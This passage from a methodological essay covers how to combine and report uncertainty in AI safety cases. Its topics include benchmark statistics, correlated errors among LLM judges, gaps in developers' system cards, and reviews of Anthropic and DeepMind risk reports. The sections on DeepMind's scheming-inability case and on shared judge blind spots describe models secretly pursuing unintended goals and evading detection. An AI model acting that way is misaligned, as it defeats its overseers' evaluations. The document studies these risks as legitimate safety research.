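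Barrett and colleagues also object that both rules penalise thoroughness, since adding any uncertain claim lowers the result. The objection is fair if the extra claims provide additional support. But if they state conditions that the argument needed all along, the lower figure is better, and the assessor was too confident in the shorter version.

### Asking why the claims are there

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed the two rules, but in their December 2025 report they no longer recommend either for general use. Both rules always give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument, and the result hardly depends on how the argument works. Their replacement depends on why an argument has several lower claims. Two claims may cover different dangers, or they may be two ways of showing the same thing, in which case adding a claim should raise confidence.

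They picture the doubt in a claim as a collection of concerns, each a scenario in which the claim is false. Every lower claim eliminates some of these concerns. If testing and static analysis (checking program code without running it) both support the claim that some software contains no unreachable code, the claim is false only in scenarios that neither method eliminates. When the methods are independent, the doubts multiply:

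doubt in the top claim = d₁ × d₂

If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) had already distinguished "alternative" arguments like this from "complementary" ones, in which the conclusion needs every part. The paper's model also lets the assessor discount each item of evidence by how well it supports the conclusion.

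The next table compares the rules using three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. Most of the formulas and figures come from Bloomfield and Rushby. The upper bound in the weakest-claim row comes from the three-abilities example.

| Rule | Formula | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if negative | All claims must hold, dependence unknown (lower bound) | 55% |
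| Product of confidences | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | All claims must hold and are independent | 61% |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | All claims must hold and each builds on the last | 76% |
| Weakest claim | Lowest c | All claims must hold, dependence unknown (upper bound) | 80% |
| Weighted sum | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Each claim covers a separate part of the risk | 86.5% |
| Strongest claim | Highest c | Claims support the same conclusion, dependence unknown (lower bound) | 90% |
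| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Claims support the same conclusion and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

The conditional chain uses 89% for the second claim given the first and 95% for the third given the first two. The weights (w) are 50%, 30% and 20%.

Whichever rule applies, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the assessor's confidence in the side-claim. If the assessor is 90% sure that testing and static analysis are diverse enough, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding static analysis appears to reduce confidence. This happens because the multiplication gives no credit when the side-claim is false, even though testing alone would still give 95%. Including that case gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

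Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the weighted sum for arguments that divide the risk by hazard. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30% from hazard 2 alone and 10% from everything else. The assessor's confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted sum is 90.5%. That figure is correct if only one of the cases will arise and the assessor doesn't know which, as when an attacker will use one of three methods. But it is too high for the claim that the system is safe in all three cases, which can't be more probable than its weakest part, at 80%. A developer who used the weighted sum for the three dangerous abilities would report 84%, the most favourable figure the bounds allow. The top claim requires every ability to be below its limit, so the product or the bounds are the right choice.

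Bloomfield and Rushby also recalculated the fragment from the cyber template. They treated its three estimates as a conditional chain because staff can respond to an attack only after monitoring has detected it. The chain gives 21.8%, the same as the product rule, and the 80% side-claim again lowers it to 17%, so the new method doesn't raise confidence in this fragment. The requirement of 99.3% per component applies to any argument with seven steps that must all succeed, and the developer can relax it only by finding a second, different way to support some of the steps.

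### Three benchmarks for one ability

Suppose the developer in the invented example runs three hacking benchmarks with different tasks. The model scores 42% on each, and each result alone justifies 84% confidence that its hacking ability is below 50%. If the errors are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.156³, or 0.4%, so confidence rises to 99.6%. If the results share one error, so that all three are right or all three are wrong, the second and third benchmarks add no evidence and confidence stays at 84%.

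The 99.6% is too high even if the measurement errors are independent. Multiplying the doubts assumes that the doubts are independent, but all three concern the same unknown ability. If the model's true ability is 51%, each of the three benchmarks has a good chance of putting it below the limit. An assessor who has several measurements of one quantity should pool them first. Here, the three independent scores have an average of 42% and a standard error of 7.9/√3, or 4.6 points, so the probability that the ability is below 50% is 96%. A developer who needs 99% would meet the requirement with the first figure but not with the second. Multiplying the doubts suits separate methods that each establish the claim in a different way, such as a benchmark and an analysis of the model's internal workings.

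### Where shared errors come from

A shared error is one source of error that affects several results at once. Benchmarks can share one in several ways.

Poor elicitation is the most serious shared source of error for an inability argument. The same team usually tests the model on every benchmark, with the same prompts and the same methods for drawing out its skill. If the team misses a technique that real attackers would find, all the scores are too low. A restrictive harness or memory limit can have the same effect. Benchmarks can also share items, for instance when they take tasks from the same old competitions, so an unusually hard task or a leaked answer counts more than once. Barrett and colleagues find the same problem outside testing, where one budget and one team may support monitoring, updates and shutdown, so a staff shortage would weaken all three.

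Researchers have measured the effect of a shared grader most closely, because they can check the verdicts of language-model judges against known answers. They divide the number of judges on a panel by the design effect to find how many independent judges the panel is equivalent to, which is the same correction used for related test items.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs with known preferences. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.41 independent ones, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, so using models from different companies didn't help. Ten judges built from five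 weaker open models had a lower correlation, 0.21, and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

Counting each judge's vote as a separate observation can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues tested samples of 100 pairs this way and then again counting each pair once. In one category of questions, 28% of the samples showed a significant difference only when every vote counted separately. In mathematics and precise instruction-following, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

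*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses simulation to estimate how much accuracy a panel of models loses when their errors are not independent. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli recorded how often each model confused one type of answer with another, separately for easy, medium and hard items. The simulation then drew each model's vote at random from its own record, independently of the others, and took the majority, 10,000 times for each item. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, but the real one only 72%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent voting would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

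People disagree on many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, and a panel might do better on clear cases of harmful behaviour. A unanimous panel is still weaker evidence than it looks. Replacing some of the language models with another kind of judge may not be enough to fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models tend to make the same mistakes.

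Shared mistakes can also bias a score. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own family. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the inflated scores make an inability claim more cautious. Shared mistakes are more worrying when the judge decides whether answers are harmful, because a judge that fails to recognize the same harms as the model may miss them on every benchmark that uses it.

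### Simulating a shared error

None of the simple formulas covers results that are partly dependent, but a short simulation does. For the invented benchmarks, it works as follows.

1. Draw one shared error, for example from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points for the prompt, grader and harness.
2. Draw a separate error for each benchmark, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points for its tasks and the randomness of the model's answers.
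3. Subtract both errors from each measured score of 42% to get a possible true ability. If all the benchmarks measure one ability, average the three results.
4. Check whether the top claim is true for these values, and repeat many thousands of times.

Confidence in the claim is the share of repetitions in which it is true, again with a flat prior. The table gives the results for different amounts of shared error, with each benchmark's total error held at 7.9 points.

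| What the three benchmarks share | Three abilities, all below 50% | One ability, below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 96% |
| Errors from prompt, grader and harness | 62% | 94% |
| Half of the error variance | 68% | 89% |
| All errors | 84% | 84% |

Shared errors lower confidence when several benchmarks support one claim. They raise it when several claims must all hold, because the failures tend to happen together, which leaves more cases with no failure at all. But if a shared error does hide a danger, the model is more likely to exceed all its limits at once.

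Errors of this kind usually push results in the same direction, so the probability that the claims about all three abilities hold will normally be between 60% and 84%. A probability near the lower bound of 53% would require errors that tend to make one claim fail when the others hold. A grader that is too strict on one benchmark and too lenient on another could have that effect.

A developer can estimate the grader's shared error from a small set of answers that people have checked, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, and the effect of the harness from a pilot study. Elicitation is harder because nobody knows what the testers missed, so the assessor has to use judgement. Suppose the assessor sees a 20% chance that the testers missed a technique that would add 10 points on every hacking benchmark. Confidence that the model's hacking ability is below its limit, based on one benchmark, then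 falls from 84% to 76%. Three benchmarks with otherwise independent errors raise it to 83%, compared with 96% if there were no chance of a missed technique. If more benchmarks were added and the average stayed at 42%, confidence would settle at 80%, since the true ability would be 42% if the elicitation was good and 52% if it wasn't. At that point, the developer would learn more by having another team try to draw out the model's ability than by adding tasks. If the missed technique affected all three dangerous abilities, confidence that all were below their limits would fall from 60% to 49%.

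For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others. Their example is a program and its test oracle, the part of the test that decides whether an output is correct. Engineers derive both from the same specification, so if the specification is wrong, the program may be wrong and the oracle may accept the incorrect output. Similarly, if a benchmark's developers misunderstand a danger, both the tasks and the scoring rule will reflect their mistake. Nobody can generate such a network automatically from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't record these dependencies. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities in their example as "plucked from the air" and think the main benefit is seeing how the result changes when an assessor changes the assumptions.

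Subjective logic is another way to work out confidence in the top claim from confidence in the results below it. It splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, so "probably false" stays distinct from "we don't know". *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns one of the logic's operations to each kind of step in a safety argument. Nine observations in favour of a claim and one against give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If a second, independent source gives the same opinion, the method adds the observations together, and the uncertainty falls to 0.09. If the sources are dependent, it averages the two opinions, and the result is the same as before. An assessor therefore still has to decide whether the sources are independent.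 Herd and colleagues acknowledge that independence often fails in practice, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model, and they leave a systematic treatment to later work.

### Implausible results

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. The two NASA researchers changed a few inputs in the examples that each method's inventors had used to illustrate it. For nine of the twelve methods, they found a case in which the result made no sense.

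One method combines evidence by a form of averaging. For a system with 21 hazards and good evidence for each, it rates support for the safety claim at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with almost entirely unfavourable evidence, the rating fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled nineteen of the other hazards, which had similarly good evidence, as a single hazard. The rating fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

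Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach this calculation. Reviewers must first judge that every claim is true and that the conclusion follows, and a hazard with such poor evidence would fail that review. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the regrouping contrived, because a real argument is divided into parts for a reason, and dividing it differently would change the confidence in each part.

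This reply works for a hazard whose evidence is plainly bad, but it is less convincing for a claim that is merely weaker than the others. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their method isn't very sensitive to one such claim among many. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that each of 20 abilities is below its limit and 84% sure of the last one. Nobody would reject the last claim outright. An equally weighted sum gives 98.3%, which hides the weak claim. The product gives 69%, and even the upper bound on confidence that all 21 abilities are below their limits is only 84%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the product and the sum of doubts as a supplementary check for weak claims, and a safety case that divides its argument by hazard should always include that check.

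Bloomfield and Rushby have a stronger reply to another counterexample. Graydon and Holloway took a method based on Bayesian networks and lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1%. The resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the list's completeness as a side-claim and multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in that claim. If confidence in the rest is 90%, the result is 76.5% when the assessor is 85% sure the list is complete, and less than 0.1% when the assessor has almost no confidence that it is.

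Graydon and Holloway also found hardly any evidence that the numbers from these methods can be trusted, a problem that changing the formula cannot fix. One team had run an experiment with 31 students, who sometimes assessed the same conclusion twice. Their two answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point on a five-point scale, depending on the type of argument. Another team had asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of its method. Graydon and Holloway proposed better tests, which would check whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different sound arguments about one system give similar figures, and whether systems with high calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

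Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with worked calculations and have not run trials of this kind. There may be too few accidents involving frontier AI for the last test. But a developer could easily try the first by giving the same argument to several assessors working separately and publishing the range of their answers with the final figure.

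## What published safety documents say about uncertainty

To do any of these calculations, an assessor needs to know how many items the developer ran, how many the model failed, how many attempts it had at each, and how closely the items are related. Developers mostly publish their evidence in system cards, also called model cards. Kaur looked for these details in nine such documents from 2023 to May 2025, three from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Only one result in the nine gave both the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate, and none gave how closely the items were related.

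Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it covers nothing from 2026. The missing denominators still matter, because a harm rate of 1% could mean 1 harmful answer in 100, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4%, or 100 in 10,000, with an interval of 0.8% to 1.2%.

### Four cases in 328 prompts

Even a result with both numbers can be hard to use. Kaur's example is from Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 prompts that Anthropic had held out for testing, the model gave a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, and Kaur considers the result informative.

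But the model had answered each prompt five times, so Anthropic scored 1,640 answers. The four cases are prompts, so dividing 4 by 1,640 would mix prompts with answers, and a reader can't work out how often a single answer is harmful. If a prompt counted as a case when any of its five answers was harmful, the four cases contain between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. If Anthropic averaged the five scores instead, some of the other 324 prompts may also have produced a harmful answer, and the total could be higher than 20.

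The card also mentions that in one of the four cases, the prompt disrupted about half of the model's answers. Kaur points out that this is a verbal description of correlation within a prompt. Without a figure for that correlation, the design effect could be anything from 1 to 5, and the 1,640 answers could be worth as few as 328 independent ones.

Kaur thinks a deployment claim should rest on the rate per answer, because users receive answers. That is right for ordinary users, but the share of prompts that fail at least once in five attempts is more relevant for an attacker who can send the same prompt repeatedly. A safety case could cite either rate if the developer reported it and named the unit.

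### Benchmarks that report a single number

Some of these gaps start with benchmark designers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of items that a model passes or fails. The benchmarks typically report this share without a confidence interval, and some of their designers call it the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues prefer "observed frequency", because the share is measured on one set of prompts and is little evidence of how often harm would occur in use.

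A missing interval is the easiest of these faults to fix, because anyone with the pass rate and the number of items can calculate the naive standard error. But a reader can't use the pass rate to work out the variation between runs, the correlation within families of items, or the effect of the grader. A benchmark that publishes the result of every attempt at every item is therefore more useful to a safety case than one that reports only the average and a naive margin of error.

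The review also found limits that an uncertainty interval would not show. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for risks that their designers already knew about, using triggers fixed in advance. Only 72 come with a statement of which risks they cover and which they leave out. Just 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for where one degree ends and the next begins.

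Yu and colleagues also propose a way to get from a refusal rate to a rate of exposure in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages that make such requests

Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests and 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, these categories made up 0.14% and 0.79% of messages. The formula gives about 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 messages for hate and about 150 for violence. (Yu and colleagues print 1,150 for violence, which doesn't follow from their inputs.) The failure rate for violence is four times the rate for hate on the benchmark, but 22 times the rate for hate once the frequency of requests is included. The share of real messages is also an estimate, so a safety case that used this formula would need to include an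 error for it.

### From sixteen answers to a "very low" risk

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lets readers follow the main evidence for this conclusion from start to finish.

Anthropic's evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's benchmarks for autonomous work, scoring too close to the top for the results to show a lack of ability. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

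| Stage | Result or wording |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 chose "<50% chance", the lowest option, and 5 chose something else |
| After Anthropic followed up with the 5 | 15 at "<50% chance", and 1 who never answered the question directly |
| Summary of the survey | None of the participants believed the model met the threshold |
| Claim about ability | The model is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields |
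| Conclusion | The risk of a catastrophe is very low |

Most of the uncertainty disappears between the second row and the third. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance would have chosen the same option as one who thought there was a 1% chance, though neither would have ruled out the possibility. METR notes that the answers are compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%, and recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

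METR rated the coarse scale as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one. That ranking is correct, because even 1,600 answers on the same scale could not have distinguished a risk of 1% from one of 45%. The small sample does add uncertainty about how many similar staff would dissent. Five dissenters out of 16 is compatible with a share anywhere from 11% to 59%, and even with none out of 15, the share could be as high as 18%.

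The survey may also have been biased. Its title referred to the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could move the result in only one direction, much like repeating a benchmark only when the model fails it. Anthropic said these employees had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR, which saw summaries of the follow-ups, found no sign of strong pressure. But it doubts that staff can judge such questions well, because developers in its own trials misjudged how much AI affected their work.

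Anthropic made two secondary claims without support. It used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that automation would reach those fields later. It also assumed that the risk was low as long as automation was not complete. METR replied that a model could speed up AI progress dangerously while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic seems to have been right about the model, but a decision-maker who had only that report in February could not have known that.

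METR objected mostly to the reasoning. It rated the information in this part of the report as sufficient, assuming Anthropic would correct its account of the employee who never answered directly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers another document about the same model, also found the evidence generally clear. METR had access to unpublished material for both reviews. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the survey review. In future, METR wants Anthropic to be able only to redact sensitive details.

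### A higher result and no stated limit

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports an exercise in which experts used the model to plan difficult biology and chemistry projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, quotes the main results. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second, higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

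The exact 95% intervals are 54% to 96% for 13 out of 16 and 62% to 98% for 14 out of 16, so the exercise can't show whether the model helped more in one scenario than in the other. These intervals are probably too narrow, because participants worked in teams and teammates are likely to give similar answers. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is hard to interpret without knowing how much graders disagreed and how much teams differed.

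The feasibility scores are the best support for Anthropic's conclusion. The exercise could have produced at most 32 reports, one for each participant in each scenario. If none of 32 independent reports scored above 3, as many as 9% of similar attempts could still do so, and this bound would be higher with fewer reports.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Not knowing that number is a bigger gap than the missing intervals. As with xAI's 2026 framework, outsiders can't check a margin around an unknown limit, however precisely the developer reports its results.

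### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed it in April using Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield helped develop. Stephen Barrett had worked on the confidence calculations for the cyber template. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft.

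DeepMind argues that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that the model lacked what it would need.

Two of the reviewers graded the evidence on a five-level scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They thought in terms of likelihood ratios but decided against publishing numbers, because the inputs would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap.

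| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The second row is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby call a measured claim, and its grade is only moderate. The useful claim, in the third row, is graded weak, mainly because the tests are narrow and the deployed system may have tools, memory and permissions that the tested model lacked.

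Measurement noise accounts for some of the doubt about the measured claim. DeepMind acknowledged that its human baselines were "very few and noisy". The stealth claim compares the model with people, so it needs a wider margin to allow for that noise, just as the invented developer needed one because it had only three apprentices. For situational awareness, the reviewers objected that DeepMind had set the pass mark arbitrarily and that it might be too low. More runs would make the score more precise, but they wouldn't justify the pass mark.

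The eleven situational awareness tasks also provide less evidence than eleven independent tasks would. Nine of them follow a single pattern, and the reviewers count about three distinct tests in all. Averaging the scores makes the problem worse because the repeated pattern gets nine elevenths of the weight. If the nine tasks always succeeded or failed together, the average would be only as precise as one from 1.5 independent tasks. If their correlation were 0.3, as in the invented hacking families, it would be as precise as one from 3.7. The five stealth tests had a different weakness, in that only two gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support and another two were weak evidence against it.

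DeepMind disclosed much of this uncertainty but made little use of it. The paper's abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the top claim in its diagram is that the model "could not" cause it. The argument goes directly from the test results to the claims, without explaining why the scores and the human baselines are reliable enough to compare. That explanation should include an estimate of the noise. DeepMind also listed the noisy baselines among its defeaters but did not estimate how much they mattered or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

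The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They found the grading useful as a discipline but its output "not directly useful". A different pair of reviewers might have graded some claims differently.

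### Probabilities in words

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report expresses its uncertainty in the wording of its claims. It claims that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across most situations is "very unlikely", and supports this with four sub-claims. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", as do the details of how Anthropic trained the models in question.

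This wording is better than treating the matter as settled, because it shows some doubt at every level. But the top claim is stronger than any of the four below it, and readers need to know why. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and the doubts are independent, they multiply to 0.5%, which counts as very unlikely. If all four depend on one error, such as a form of misalignment that nobody at Anthropic has thought of, the chance stays at 20%. Anthropic's wording therefore assumes that the lines of evidence are fairly independent, even though they come largely from one company.

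The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A language model can check the reasoning with little effort, but it may share blind spots with the models under assessment. The studies of judge panels found this problem in grading.

### An estimate that kept its interval

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic shows that a conclusion can include its uncertainty interval. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

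METR's overall conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a wider range for this conclusion, roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The wider range is appropriate because a conclusion about capabilities depends on more than the noise in benchmark scores. Both ranges indicate that progress has sped up, but the pace may or may not have doubled.

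The choice of models also affected the estimate. It was about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Both figures lie within the first interval, but a developer that reported only on its public models would have shown a smaller acceleration.

METR also collected employees' own estimates. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People can be much more productive at their own tasks without speeding up the whole company by the same factor. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to treat a staff survey as a measurement of progress.

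### Why developers report so little

Anthropic redacted much of METR's study. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

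This is a serious reason to withhold methods, and a similar one applies to test questions about weapons. But publishing the number of runs or a standard error would help neither a competitor nor an attacker, so these are poor reasons to withhold them. Kaur notes that a laboratory can report a calibrated upper bound using only data it already has. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case suggest that a developer with confidential evidence should at least state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

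Time is another obstacle. The DeepMind review took four person-months for a single round of comments, and the reviewers expect developers under commercial pressure to want something quicker. METR began its review of the February risk report on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had published a risk assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's review did not cover. Repeating tests before release also takes time, though calculating an interval from existing results takes almost none.

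Developers also rely on expert judgement to interpret their results. Business Standard reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, while Google DeepMind combines them with attacks by specialist teams. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions on its risk thresholds as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel, and thinks most of them turn out well. When experts weigh the evidence informally, there is no obvious place for a standard error. But experts' answers also vary, as the survey of 16 employees showed, and readers can't assess a judgement without the reasons for it. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises companies for usually not explaining why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe.

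A complete error estimate is also difficult to produce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains that each step from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variance. "It's a mess," Reuel said. A developer can still report the part of the error it has measured and list the sources it hasn't measured.

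Some tests are risky to run. Anthropic sometimes switches off a model's standard safeguards to measure its underlying behaviour. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, the company temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. A developer has a safety reason to run such tests only a few times, and it should then report a correspondingly wide interval.

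Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends more thorough reporting and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's account of the recommendations lists three priorities for developers: defining what they want to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting statistical uncertainty. Anthropic also advises developers to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results. It warns that scores can change with the order of the answer options, or when a multiple-choice question becomes open-ended.

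The recommendations would have helped with several of the documents described here. For example, defining the measurement in advance might have exposed the problem with a survey whose lowest option was "<50% chance". The recommendations help less with claims that a model is within a limit. Anthropic says the purpose of reporting uncertainty is to let readers tell real improvements from noise, and its example is the claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor". An interval around the difference between two models can support that claim even when both models are over the limit.

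## What replication shows and when to require it

Documenting a test setup helps only if somebody then repeats the test. Replication means obtaining a result again, and evaluators do it in four ways. They can re-run the same test with the same software, re-implement it by giving the same items to the same model through different software, or use fresh items of the same kind. They can also ask an independent evaluator to repeat the test, who may keep or replace the original items and software.

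A replication can reveal errors only in the parts of the test that it changes. The table shows this for the invented benchmark, where one score of 42% justified 84% confidence that the model's ability is below 50%. The last column gives the confidence after the model scores 42% again on a second test.

| Kind of replication | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves untouched | Confidence after a second 42% |
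|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the same test | Luck in the model's answers, temporary machine faults | Anything wrong with the tasks, prompt, harness or grader | 86% |
| Re-implementing it | Luck in the answers, software bugs, effects of prompt and harness | Faulty, leaked or unrepresentative tasks | 87% |
| Fresh items in new families, same setup | Luck in the answers and in the choice of tasks, leaked answers | Errors in the setup, blind spots of the people who write the tasks | 91% |
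| Independent evaluator with its own tasks and setup | All of the above errors, and choices that favour the developer | Mistakes that both teams make, such as overlooking the same technique | 92% |

Re-running adds so little because both runs use the same tasks, and the choice of tasks causes most of the variance. These figures account only for noise, so they understate the value of replicating with new software and new people, which might also expose weak elicitation.

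### How much re-running can achieve

Zhou and colleagues measured the value of re-running in their June 2026 study of 16 models and 99 programming problems. The problems came from LeetCode, an exercise site whose own judge marked all 15,840 attempts, and each model tried every problem five times under each of two prompts. From the results they calculated a variance ceiling, the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance of a score:

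variance ceiling = 1 + run variance / item variance

The median was 1.34 and the range 1.05 to 1.71, so endless repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. When the intervals accounted for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were indistinguishable.

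The ceiling depends on the benchmark and the settings. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 where they could, and they point out that a higher temperature, or more problems of middling difficulty, would raise the ceiling. Hacking tasks may well be noisier. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times, and results were mixed on 49% of the tasks for one model and 57% for the other. Under Wang's curve, run noise accounts for half the variance of unrelated tasks, so the ceiling is 2. On the invented benchmark it is 1.24, because related tasks and the setup add variance that re-running can't remove.

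Zhou and colleagues also work out how many runs (R) per problem give the most precision for the money:

R = √(run variance / item variance × cost of a new problem / cost of one attempt)

In their data, repeating attempts becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one attempt. If a new hacking task cost 100 times as much as one attempt, the hypothetical developer should run each task about five times.

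*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a single run puts models in the wrong order. Eight models answered 105 mathematics problems in Spanish and English, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers ran each model three times in every condition at a temperature of 0.7 and marked the answers by hand. Of the 12 single-run rankings, 10 had at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. But the extra runs did not change which models differed significantly from the baseline model, and they reduced the average standard error by only 5%, from 2.88 points to 2.73. If all the error had come from random variation between runs, three runs would have cut it by 42%.

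They recommend at least two runs, which removed about 83% of the wrong orderings. That figure probably overstates the benefit of the second run, since two runs supply two thirds of the data in the three-run ranking used for comparison. The 10 out of 12 figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because eight models make 28 pairs and one swap between nearly equal models was enough to count.

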